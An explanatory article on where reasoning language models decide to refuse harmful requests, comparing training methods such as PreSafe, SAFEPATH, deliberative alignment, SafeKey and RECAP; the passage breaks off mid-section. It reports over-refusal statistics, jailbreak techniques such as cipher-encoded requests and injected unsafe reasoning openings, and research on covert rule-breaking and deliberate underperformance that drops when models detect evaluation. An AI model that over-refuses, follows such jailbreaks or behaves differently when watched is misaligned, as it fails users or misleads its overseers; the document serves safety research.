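# Where in its reasoning a language model should decide to refuse

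## How a reasoning model produces a reply and where it can refuse

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it writes an answer for the user. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek all sell such models. Developers also train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and a reasoning model can refuse at several points. Refusing early takes little compute and shows the user very little. If the model refuses later, it has already written down what it was going to do, so it can base the decision on more text. Researchers and companies disagree about which point is best.

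### From prompt to answer

Models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages in this process. In the first, prefill, the model processes the user's prompt, doing much of the computation for its tokens in parallel. In the second, decode, the model produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on the prompt and everything written so far. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token it could write next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. An ordinary model also cannot delete a token it has written.

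The same loop produces the reasoning trace. Traces "really are just text", as the programmer Armin Ronacher puts it. The model writes a marker that opens the trace, then the trace, then a marker that opens the final answer, and the provider's software splits the trace and the answer into separate streams. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives the length of a trace as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

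Providers differ in how much of the trace they return. The interface described in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the whole trace, which a developer can stream to the user before the answer. OpenAI withholds the raw trace but offers a summary on request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw trace, recent models return an empty field in its place by default, and a developer who asks for a summary gets one written by a different model.

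Replies don't always follow the order of prompt, trace, answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can write visible text before it starts thinking and again between stretches of thinking. Claude can think between calls to outside tools, and it can skip the trace when a request is simple. The basic order is still enough to show where a model could decide to refuse.

### The points at which a refusal can fall

When a chat model has no reasoning trace, the first token it writes is the first token the user reads. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, observe that such a model cannot deliberate before it opens with something like "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can", so it has to decide whether to refuse at the boundary between the prompt and the reply. This is a little too strong, since a model can write "Sure" and break off three sentences later. But models seldom learn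 to do this, because safety training tends to change their behaviour mainly over the first few tokens, a weakness known as shallow safety alignment.

A reasoning model can refuse at more points than a model that answers directly. It can refuse before the reasoning trace begins, based on the prompt alone. It can refuse during the trace, by working through what the user is asking for, concluding that it should not help, and then closing the trace and writing a short refusal as its final answer. It can also stop partway through the answer, after the user has received some paragraphs of help. Finally, the model or another program can read the completed answer and withhold or retract it.

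Any of these descriptions can be ambiguous, because a model may decide to refuse well before the refusal appears. No variable inside a model is labelled "refuse", but researchers can cut the text off at some token and let the model continue from there many times. If nearly every continuation ends in a refusal, the decision had formed by that token. The user learns of it only in the final answer. A model might decide in its opening sentence and then reason for another 1,900 tokens, and anyone timing the visible refusal would call that a late decision.

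The other common tool for finding a decision before the text expresses it is a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes in a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute at each token) and estimates some property from them, such as whether a refusal is coming. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used one of the simplest sort, a logistic regression:

P(refusal | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

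Here h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Yin and colleagues trained this probe on 256 examples, got over 95% accuracy on validation examples, and then ran it along whole reasoning traces. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score climbed, stayed high for most of the trace, and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer, where the model complied. This pattern can be read as a refusal that formed during the reasoning but never reached the user.

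A probe shows that activations carry information about refusal, but not that the model acts on that information. Yin and colleagues took their refusals from harmful prompts and their normal replies from ordinary chat, so their probe could have scored well partly by recognising harmful subject matter.

Providers run other programs around the model, and these can also refuse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases for developers. When Claude itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. When a request fails a check on the input, the developer gets an error code. When a streaming classifier, a separate system that scores the answer as the model writes it, finds a violation, the reply ends with a machine-readable code that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. In Anthropic's sample of this last case, the reply already contains a greeting when it is stopped.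 The model had not decided to refuse and would presumably have continued. So a refusal halfway through an answer may come from the classifier and be no evidence of when the model decides to refuse.

One more tool turns up often in this literature. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and here the distributions are usually two models' probabilities for the next token, given the same text so far. For distributions P and Q the formula is

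D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. Suppose that before safety training a model starts its reply to some harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and that training reverses the two figures. The divergence at that token is then 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the two versions agree exactly at some later token, the divergence there is zero. (Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.) Computed token by token along a reply, the measure shows where training changed the model's behaviour and where it left things as they were.

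### Two error rates

A system that refuses can make two kinds of mistake, and *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines a rate for each. The over-refusal rate is the probability that the system refuses a harmless request. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the probability that it gives an unsafe answer to a harmful request.

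It is trivial to get a perfect score on either one. A program that answers "no" to everything never complies with a harmful request, and a program that never refuses has an over-refusal rate of zero. One might still hope that real models sit on a line between these extremes, so that knowing one rate would give a fair idea of the other. Al Hasan and Biswas tested this on 21 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and found a correlation of −0.032, which is to say none. Their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that look risky, show how far apart models can land:

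| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Airavata does badly on both harmless and harmful prompts, refusing two in five of the harmless ones and giving unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen does well on both. These models are small, and old by the standards of late 2026, so their figures are weak evidence about current products. Even so, if a paper reports only a fall in harmful compliance, its method may help the model decide better or may just make it refuse more.

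The harmful compliance rate is also less reliable than the over-refusal rate. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges to label every reply. The judges' rates had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. One judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% and the other gave it 1.12%, a tenfold difference. The judges disagreed mostly about partial compliance, such as incomplete help or an answer with many disclaimers. Small differences in harmful compliance between papers that used different judges therefore mean little.

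Some researchers combine both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats refusal like a detection test. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, precision is the share of its refusals that are of harmful requests, and the F1 score combines the two. This lowers the score of a model that avoids one error by often making the other. Of two earlier training methods in the comparison, one refused few harmless requests but gave limited protection, while the other protected well but refused too many harmless requests.

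But precision depends heavily on the mix of requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. On a test with 500 of each, it makes 450 correct refusals and 25 mistaken ones, for a precision of about 95%. If only 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, which is probably closer to ordinary use, the same model makes 9 correct refusals and about 50 mistaken ones, and its precision falls to roughly 15%. Reporting the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests side by side avoids this problem.

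### What waiting costs

A model that refuses later uses more time and tokens before it does so. Suppose that, without refusing, a model would write a 2,000-token trace and then a 300-token answer at 100 tokens a second, and that the provider streams the answer as the model writes it. The times in this example start when the model is ready to write its first token and exclude the few tokens of the refusal message.

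| Where the refusal falls | Time elapsed | User may have seen, trace shown | User may have seen, trace hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trace | 0 s | Nothing | Nothing |
| One fifth of the way through the trace | 4 s | 400 tokens of reasoning | Nothing |
| At the end of the trace | 20 s | All 2,000 tokens of reasoning | Nothing |
| Halfway through the answer | 21.5 s | The trace and 150 tokens of the answer | 150 tokens of the answer |
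| On the completed answer | 23 s | The trace and the whole answer | The whole answer |

If the trace is hidden, the top three rows differ to the user only in the wait. A model can spend 20 seconds reasoning through a dangerous request in detail, then refuse and disclose nothing. If the trace is shown, the same refusal may come too late, because a trace that works out how to do something harmful can be as useful to the reader as an answer. Summaries fall somewhere in between, since they can stream while the model is still thinking and reveal the main ideas without the full text.

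The bottom row holds only if the provider streams the answer. A provider could instead hold the answer back until it has checked the full text, and then a refusal at 23 seconds would expose none of the answer. But this would also delay replies to harmless questions. With a hidden trace, those users would see a blank screen for 23 seconds instead of 20, and the added delay would grow with longer answers.

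Reasoning takes up most of the time in this example, which is why *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from the model-benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes it in "time to first answer token", the wait before the user gets any of the answer. The example's speed of 100 tokens a second is a round number and slightly high. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second on its highest reasoning setting, and *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 78.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At those speeds, the full 2,300 tokens would take about 43 and 29 seconds, respectively. Trace length matters more. A trace of 20,000 tokens, well within the range OpenAI describes, would increase the wait for a refusal at the end of the trace from 20 seconds to 200, while a refusal before the trace would still require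 no reasoning time.

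## The case for refusing before the reasoning starts

A model that refuses as soon as it has read the prompt never writes the 2,000-token trace in the example above. The provider doesn't pay for the reasoning, and users who can see traces don't find a half-finished plan there. The model also sends out nothing harmful that someone would have to retract later.

Apart from these savings, there is some evidence that early decisions are better. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) made five small models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 answer directly by closing the trace as soon as it opened. On StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, the harmfulness score fell to zero for both the 7-billion-parameter model (from 49.2 out of 100) and the 32-billion-parameter model (from 19.8). So these models could already refuse, but often didn't when they reasoned first. This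 fits the drop in the refusal score that Yin and colleagues saw at the end of the trace. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that activations at the first token of the trace already predict the outcome, so waiting for the rest may gain little.

Switching the reasoning trace off for everyone would be a poor solution, because without it the 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 70% to 13%. The model has to refuse harmful requests at the start and still reason about everything else.

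PreSafe, a training method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated with the F1 score described earlier, aims to make a model decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. A small classifier first learns which requests a safer model refuses. The safer model can be the same model with its trace off. The reasoning model then trains on examples of refusing harmful requests before the trace and reasoning normally about harmless ones. At the same time, an extra output learns to predict the classifier's refusal probability from the model's activations on the prompt, which pushes information about the decision into those activations before the model writes anything. The classifier and the extra output are not used after training.

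Across six models, PreSafe cut the harmful compliance rate on StrongReject from 26.0–67.0% to 2.9–7.1%. On WildJailbreak, a harder benchmark, the rate fell from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8%. When the researchers trained one model without the extra output, it complied with 53.6% of the WildJailbreak requests instead of 18.8%.

### Steering the model with its opening words

A model can also begin safely without refusing. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so changing the first few shifts the probabilities of all the later ones. If safety training acts mainly on the opening of a reply, a small change should have the most effect there.

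In SAFEPATH, Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned models to begin their reasoning traces with a fixed eight-token phrase, "Let's think about safety first", whenever the prompt was harmful. They didn't train the models on what should follow the phrase, so each model continues reasoning in its own way. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they added mathematics problems with ordinary solutions to preserve its reasoning ability. The training used 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems, and took a minute and a half.

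That model's harmfulness score fell from 37.3 to zero on StrongReject and from 36.2 to 7.7 on BeaverTails, another safety benchmark. The StrongReject result is based on only 60 prompts, and the BeaverTails result on 1,000. The model's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.0% on AIME, a difference of one problem in 30, but from 90.4% to 84.0% on MATH500, an easier set.

With SAFEPATH, the model only mentions safety at the start and decides whether to refuse during the trace, but the placement still matters. Jeung and colleagues also inserted the phrase without any training and compared this with a similar reminder at the end of the trace. Harmfulness scores were 30.4 points lower with the early phrase in the 7-billion-parameter model and 18.1 points lower in the 8-billion-parameter model.

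They then trained the model to open with a firmer statement. With "I can't answer this question for safety reasons", the BeaverTails score fell to 2.0, but accuracy on MATH500 fell to 75.8%. With "I think it's a harmful request", accuracy fell to 47.6%, because the model started treating mathematics problems as harmful and stopping. Training a model to commit to refusal from the first token can evidently make it refuse harmless requests too, at least after such brief training.

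SAFEPATH worked much less well in another group's tests. When Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, applied it to the same 8-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful replies on StrongReject fell only from 54.0% to 51.4%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose slightly. They used a different judge, which could explain the higher starting point but hardly explains why the improvement mostly disappeared. They also trained every method with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. SAFEPATH trains for only 20 to 100 steps, so the added weights may barely have changed. Either way, the original result seems sensitive to training details.

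Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, steer a model toward refusing harmful requests by choosing only the first token of its reply, with no training. They collected 72 refusals from a model, two for each of 36 harmful requests, and counted the first tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B every refusal began with "I", as in "I cannot". In Llama-2-7B 87.5% did, and the rest began with "As" or "It". Their method draws the first token of every reply from this distribution and lets the model write the rest as usual. A harmless question can still get a helpful answer that begins with "I", but when the request is harmful, "I" leads into a refusal much more naturally than "Sure" does.

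The harmful compliance rate, averaged over eight kinds of attack, fell from 78.5% to 8.0% in Vicuna-7B and from 50.8% to 15.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Gu and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound risky. Over-refusal rose by two percentage points or less in three of their four models, but in Gemma it rose from 12.0% to 20.8%. Llama-2 took 2% longer per token.

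Gu and colleagues also tested forcing the first four tokens of a typical refusal. This made Llama-2 about 3% safer than forcing one token, but lowered its usability score by 23.5%, compared with 1.5% for the single token. Even one token lowers performance when the format of the answer matters. They describe the loss on programming and mathematics as "extremely marginal", which is fair for mathematics, but on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5 dropped from 72.0% to 63.4%, even after they had removed the introductory sentence that the forced token produces.

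All four are chat models without a reasoning trace. It is still unknown whether a forced "I" would help more at the start of a trace or at the start of the final answer.

### Writing a short assessment and then a decision

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method of the same name that makes the model write down its decision, which neither the safety phrase nor the forced "I" shows. The model first writes a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause real harm, then a line with one word, COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. They designed the method for conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages.

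The training uses scripted conversations that the researchers know to be harmful or harmless. The model goes through each one 16 times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the decision in the final turn matches the type of conversation and a reply follows it, and otherwise 0. The reply is required because a model could otherwise earn the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping. A simple rule can check both conditions, so the training needs no judge. Ma and colleagues also built a version with a judge and a third option, a safe redirection of the request. The table shows the version without a judge. The safety figures are averages over five benchmarks of multi-turn conversations, and XSB is a second set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

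| Model | Safe replies | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to use the format | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to use the format | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

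The safety gains are large. Most of Llama's gain comes from the training, while slightly more than half of Qwen3's comes from the format alone. Ma and colleagues describe the drawback as "somewhat higher over-refusal", which understates it. Qwen3's over-refusal rate more than tripled on both benchmarks, and both trained models refused over half of the harmless prompts in XSB.

Ma and colleagues tested whether this training, too, acts mainly on the first few tokens. They computed the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models at each token, with both models using the format. The divergence was spread over the assessment phase, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. They conclude that the effect of training had moved from an opening phrase to the assessment and the decision.

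This measurement is somewhat indirect. To score the models on identical text, Ma and colleagues gave them a reply that the original model had written without the format, so it contained no assessment or decision. The curve therefore shows how far from the start of the reply the models diverge, and the "assessment phase" is the part of the reply where an assessment would normally appear.

Ma and colleagues found stronger evidence that the decision controls the reply by intervening on it. In 104 test conversations, they replaced the model's assessment and decision with their own and let it write only the reply. After a forced REFUSE, even the untrained models replied safely every time. After a forced COMPLY, the untrained models became far less safe. The trained models stayed much safer, so training had changed how they reply as well as which decision they choose. In a separate test, retraining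 Llama without the decision line did more damage than any other change. On attacks written by people, that model was less safe than the original.

ShallowDefend gives only partial support to refusing before the reasoning trace. Llama-3.1 has no trace, so its assessment comes first. But Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on, and it writes its usual trace before the assessment and the decision. The Qwen3 results are therefore evidence for deciding before the answer, which is equally consistent with deciding during the reasoning.

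### Screening the request with a separate classifier

A provider can also leave the early decision to a separate program, an input classifier, which scores the request. If the score passes some threshold, the larger main model never runs, which saves even the compute needed to process the prompt. The provider can also add or update the classifier without retraining the main model.

The classifier receives only the request, and earlier messages if the provider passes them along, so it has to predict what the model would write. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested how well classifiers can do this on a collection in which 3.6% of the prompt-and-response pairs were harmful. Without the response, one fine-tuned classifier had a recall of 0.610 and a precision of 0.465. In 1,000 exchanges, 36 of them harmful, it would catch about 22, miss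 14, and flag another 25 that weren't harmful. Some of those 25 may have been harmful requests that the model refused anyway, and blocking those would do no damage.

The best classifier in that study got almost all of its improvement from reading the response. The comparison is somewhat unfair to input screening, because the fine-tuned classifiers were trained on prompts and responses together. A classifier trained on prompts alone might do better, but the study didn't include one.

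### When the prompt doesn't show the intent

Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The person might be a parent who has just found an open bottle, or somebody planning to hurt a relative. A model that must decide immediately can judge only by the wording, and it can easily learn to refuse anything that sounds bad.

Training a model to refuse before it reasons can make it refuse harmless requests. Lee and colleagues tested a training method that replaces the reasoning with a fixed line followed by a refusal. On XSTest, it raised the over-refusal rate of the smallest Qwen3 model from 5.2% to 83.6%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.4% to 37.6%. PreSafe did much better on harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Its models refused between 7.0% and 13.8% of them, compared with 4.0% to 16.8% before training, but few of these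 requests would test a model's judgement of intent.

Models also make the opposite mistake. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models. The average safety rate was 100% when a short prompt stated a harmful aim openly, but 52% to 60% when the model had to infer the aim.

One reply is that a model may need only a sentence or two to consider intent, rather than a full trace. ShallowDefend offers some support for this. When Ma and colleagues removed the assessment line and kept the decision, safety fell only a little, but over-refusal rose. The assessment seems to help the model avoid refusing harmless requests. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) applies the same idea to input screening. Its classifier states the user's intent in one sentence before it labels the request.

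I would put more weight on this reply if the complete version of ShallowDefend didn't refuse so many harmless prompts.

The assessment therefore answers only part of the objection. It helps when briefly considering the wording is enough, but when a question has both harmless and harmful uses, no amount of thought about the prompt will show which one the user intends. A written assessment is also a short piece of reasoning, so anyone who relies on one concedes that some reasoning should come before the decision, and the dispute is then partly about how much.

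Another reply is to refuse early only in clear cases and let the model reason about the rest. This requires the model to recognise the clear cases while it reads the prompt. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) looked for internal signs of concern in a medical model as it read openly unsafe requests. They appeared for 11 of the 14 requests the model then refused, for all six unsafe requests it carried out, and for none of 20 harmless ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can recognise an unsafe request early and still not refuse it. Training like PreSafe's, which ties the activations on the prompt to a decision, is a sensible response to this.

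### When a harmless request gets a harmful answer

Sometimes a prompt shows no sign of harm but the answer is harmful. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) rated the severity of prompts and their answers, and found 40 cases in which the answer was worse than the prompt. In 32 of these, the prompt had a severity of zero in all four categories of harm. Reviewing only the answers to prompts that scored 1 or more would have covered 77.3% of the harmful answers overall, but missed all 32 of these. Only 12.8% of the answers reviewed would have been harmful.

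The cases that early refusal missed were mostly mild, which counts in its favour. Of the 32 missed answers, 29 had a severity of 1, three had a severity of 2, and none reached 3. Every answer at level 3 followed a prompt that already showed some sign of risk. A provider worried mainly about the worst outcomes might accept these misses, but catching them requires checking the answer as well.

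## The case for deciding during the reasoning

A reasoning model can catch harm that the prompt doesn't reveal by working out in its trace what the user wants and what an answer would contain. Checking the answer can also catch this harm, but only after the answer is written. If the trace is hidden, the user never sees the model switch from complying to refusing.

OpenAI made the best-known version of this argument in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduced a training method of the same name. OpenAI blamed both harmful compliance and over-refusal partly on models having to respond instantly, with no time to think through borderline requests. It also blamed earlier training methods, which gave a model many labelled examples and left it to infer the policy behind them. OpenAI proposed to teach the model the written policy directly and train it to apply that policy in its reasoning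 trace.

Its example comes from o1, an early reasoning model. A user encodes a request in a simple cipher and adds instructions that push the model to comply, so nothing in the prompt looks objectionable. In the trace, the model decodes the message and finds a question about hiding payments from the police. It recalls the policy on illicit behaviour, considers that the business in question might be legal, notices that the user is trying to trick it, and then refuses in one sentence. To refuse at the first token, the model would have had to do all of this in its activations.

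### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety examples. For each training request, it puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model then writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, the judge, also has the policy and scores the results, and OpenAI filters the examples by these scores.

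OpenAI then deletes the policy from the system prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, traces and answers. The method depends on this deletion because, to reproduce traces that cite the missing policy, the model has to learn the policy's content as well as how to reason with it. When a user sends a new request, the model can then recall the relevant rules without having them in the prompt.

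The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge again has the policy, but according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, it sees only the request and the answer, not the trace. The model therefore can't raise its score directly by writing a trace that sounds good. OpenAI shapes the traces earlier, by example, during fine-tuning.

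The process needs no human-written answers or traces. It also differs from Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to produce training labels. According to OpenAI, the model that learns from those labels never receives the principles.

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 balanced two goals better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro: resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) on StrongReject and answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because o1 differed from the other three in much more than its safety training. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also notes that people had designed the jailbreaks against models that don't reason about a policy. Attacks aimed at the reasoning trace would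 have been a harder test.

OpenAI used the method across its o-series, including o3, and in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the same two training stages for gpt-oss-20b. They found that the model decides gradually over its reasoning trace when the outcome is in doubt.

Researchers have also used the method against misconduct by the model itself. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* covers "covert actions", such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training data, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the traces often showed that the model knew it was being evaluated, and the researchers found that this awareness reduces covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

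### Training the sentence where a trace turns

Deliberative alignment trains on the whole trace, whereas *SafeKey* concentrates on one sentence. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) noticed that a trace usually begins by restating the request, and that the next sentence tends to show whether the answer will be safe. They call this the key sentence. The answer will probably be safe if the sentence is something like "Hmm, this is concerning", and will probably be unsafe if it starts planning how to help. In a manual check of 30 traces from each of two models, all 60 began with a restatement, and a key sentence followed in 86.7% of one model's traces and 100% of the other's.

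They also found that a model often fails to use what it has just written. They collected 148 restatements of requests from successful attacks on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, then showed the same model only the restatement and asked whether the original request was safe. It judged 80.4% correctly, even though it had gone along with every one of those requests. Every request was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. Still, in most of these cases the model had enough information in its own trace to object.

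SafeKey adds two training objectives to ordinary fine-tuning on examples of safe reasoning. The first uses two small classifiers, one reading the model's activations over the request and its restatement, the other over the restatement alone. Both learn to predict whether the request is harmful, and the model trains along with them, so its activations come to carry that information before the key sentence. The second objective hides the request and trains the model to write the key sentence from the restatement alone. The total loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

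L = L(text) + 0.2 · L(classifiers) + 0.2 · L(hidden request)

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues switched on the added objectives after 60% of the training because using them from the start interfered with learning. They discarded the classifiers once training ended.

The next table compares the original models with versions trained by ordinary fine-tuning and by SafeKey. The harmful share is the share of replies that a judge gave the worst of five grades, averaged over six benchmarks. The judge read the traces as well as the answers. The XSTest score measures how often a model answers harmless prompts, so higher is better.

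| Model | Harmful replies | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 51.9% | 94.4 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.6% | 77.2 |
| 7B, SafeKey | 17.8% | 70.4 |
| 8B, original | 49.5% | 96.8 |
| 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 23.2% | 82.6 |
| 8B, SafeKey | 16.3% | 78.2 |
| 14B, original | 36.9% | 97.4 |
| 14B, ordinary fine-tuning | 17.6% | 87.4 |
| 14B, SafeKey | 11.1% | 83.2 |

SafeKey makes every model about seven percentage points safer than ordinary fine-tuning does. But the fine-tuning itself greatly lowers scores on XSTest, and SafeKey lowers them by another four to seven points. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to training data with too few borderline requests. That may be right, but if reasoning mainly helps by improving judgement in borderline cases, it should have helped with these requests.

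Most of the gain comes from the classifiers. On their own, they lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's share of harmful responses to 18.5%, while the hidden-request objective alone lowered it to 24.8%. PreSafe, which has the model decide to refuse before the trace, trains activations much as these classifiers do. SafeKey's results are therefore better evidence for deciding a few sentences into the trace than for deliberating at length.

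### Training a model to recover from a bad start

If the first few sentences of a trace affect the rest so strongly, a bad start is a serious problem. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They took the first 200 words of traces by the least safe of five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, inserted them into the other models' traces, and let those models continue. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers on StrongReject fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

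Good openings also made answers safer. When the smallest model continued from the largest one's openings, its share of safe answers rose from 14.0% to 51.1%. Peng and colleagues report an average improvement of 91.7% from good openings, but this figure averages relative changes and comes mostly from the smallest model. The 14-billion-parameter model gained less than two percentage points.

So what a model writes in its trace clearly affects what it does, and the case for deciding there depends on this. But in the same experiment, models followed bad reasoning that they should have corrected. Peng and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers reached through the model's own reasoning. A model trained this way gets little practice at correcting someone else's mistakes.

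Their method, RECAP, supplies the practice. For half of the safety-related training prompts, they insert an opening that points the wrong way. Harmful requests get an opening from a model that is inclined to help with them. Harmless requests get one from a model that refuses too much. The model continues from there, and only its final answer earns a reward, so it scores well only if it abandons the line of reasoning it was given. The training compares several attempts at the same prompt, and attempt i gets the score

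A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the reward. Attempts that beat the average become more likely. The inserted words don't count towards the update, so the model never learns to write them. One consequence of this design is that the model must recover occasionally from the start: if every attempt at a prompt follows the bad opening and earns nothing, the training discards that prompt.

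Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The first three columns of results show how often answers were safe, and the last shows helpfulness on harmless prompts. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | StrongReject | StrongReject, unsafe opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 |
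| Llama 8B, ordinary training | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary training | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 96.8 |
| Qwen 14B, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 96.8 |

Ordinary training already handles nearly all plainly harmful requests. RECAP's advantage is on disguised requests and corrupted reasoning traces, and unlike SafeKey, it doesn't refuse more harmless prompts as a result. Its math scores did not fall, and its replies stayed about the same length.

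The openings inserted into the model's reasoning on harmful requests during training have to be unsafe. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning instead, the model ended up less safe than with no insertion, apparently because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. The model also needs practice at starting its own reasoning. It was less safe when every harmful request in training came with an unsafe opening than when only some did.

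However, not all of RECAP's results favour deciding in the trace. In one test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with unsafe reasoning in favour of complying, so that the model wrote only the answer. The RECAP models still answered safely 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary training. This is an excellent defence, but the models can't have decided to refuse in a trace they didn't write, so they must have recovered at the start of the answer.

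### When the trace and the answer disagree

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) use the term "deceptive safety alignment" for replies to harmful requests in which the reasoning is unsafe but the answer is safe, or the reverse. A refusal that appears only in the answer is an example of the first kind, which they describe as more common.

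A trace counts as safe if at least one sentence recognises the harmful intent and refuses, stops or redirects because of it, or if a classifier finds nothing harmful in the trace as a whole. A model that explores a harmful request at length and then concludes that it should refuse is therefore consistent by this definition. The deceptive safety alignment rate is the share of replies in which the verdict on the trace differs from the verdict on the answer. "Deceptive" is too strong a word, since the measure compares two pieces of text and doesn't test whether a model is trying to mislead anyone.

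On StrongReject, the rate was 26.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 5.8% for Gemma4-8B and zero for gpt-oss-20b. When an unsafe opening was inserted into the reasoning trace, the rate rose to 37.4% for Gemma4-8B but only to 1.6% for gpt-oss-20b. One would hope for such a small increase from a model trained with deliberative alignment, though gpt-oss-20b differs from the others in many ways.

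Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues also compared activations and found that models separate harmful from harmless requests more sharply at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning trace. They think the likely cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. That explanation doesn't fit all of their models. The Llama model distilled from R1 is one of the clearest examples of the pattern, but Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning on R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning. At most, it could have picked up the pattern from R1.

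Their remedy, SARA, rewards the trace directly. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ · R(trace) · R(recognition) + ½ · R(answer)

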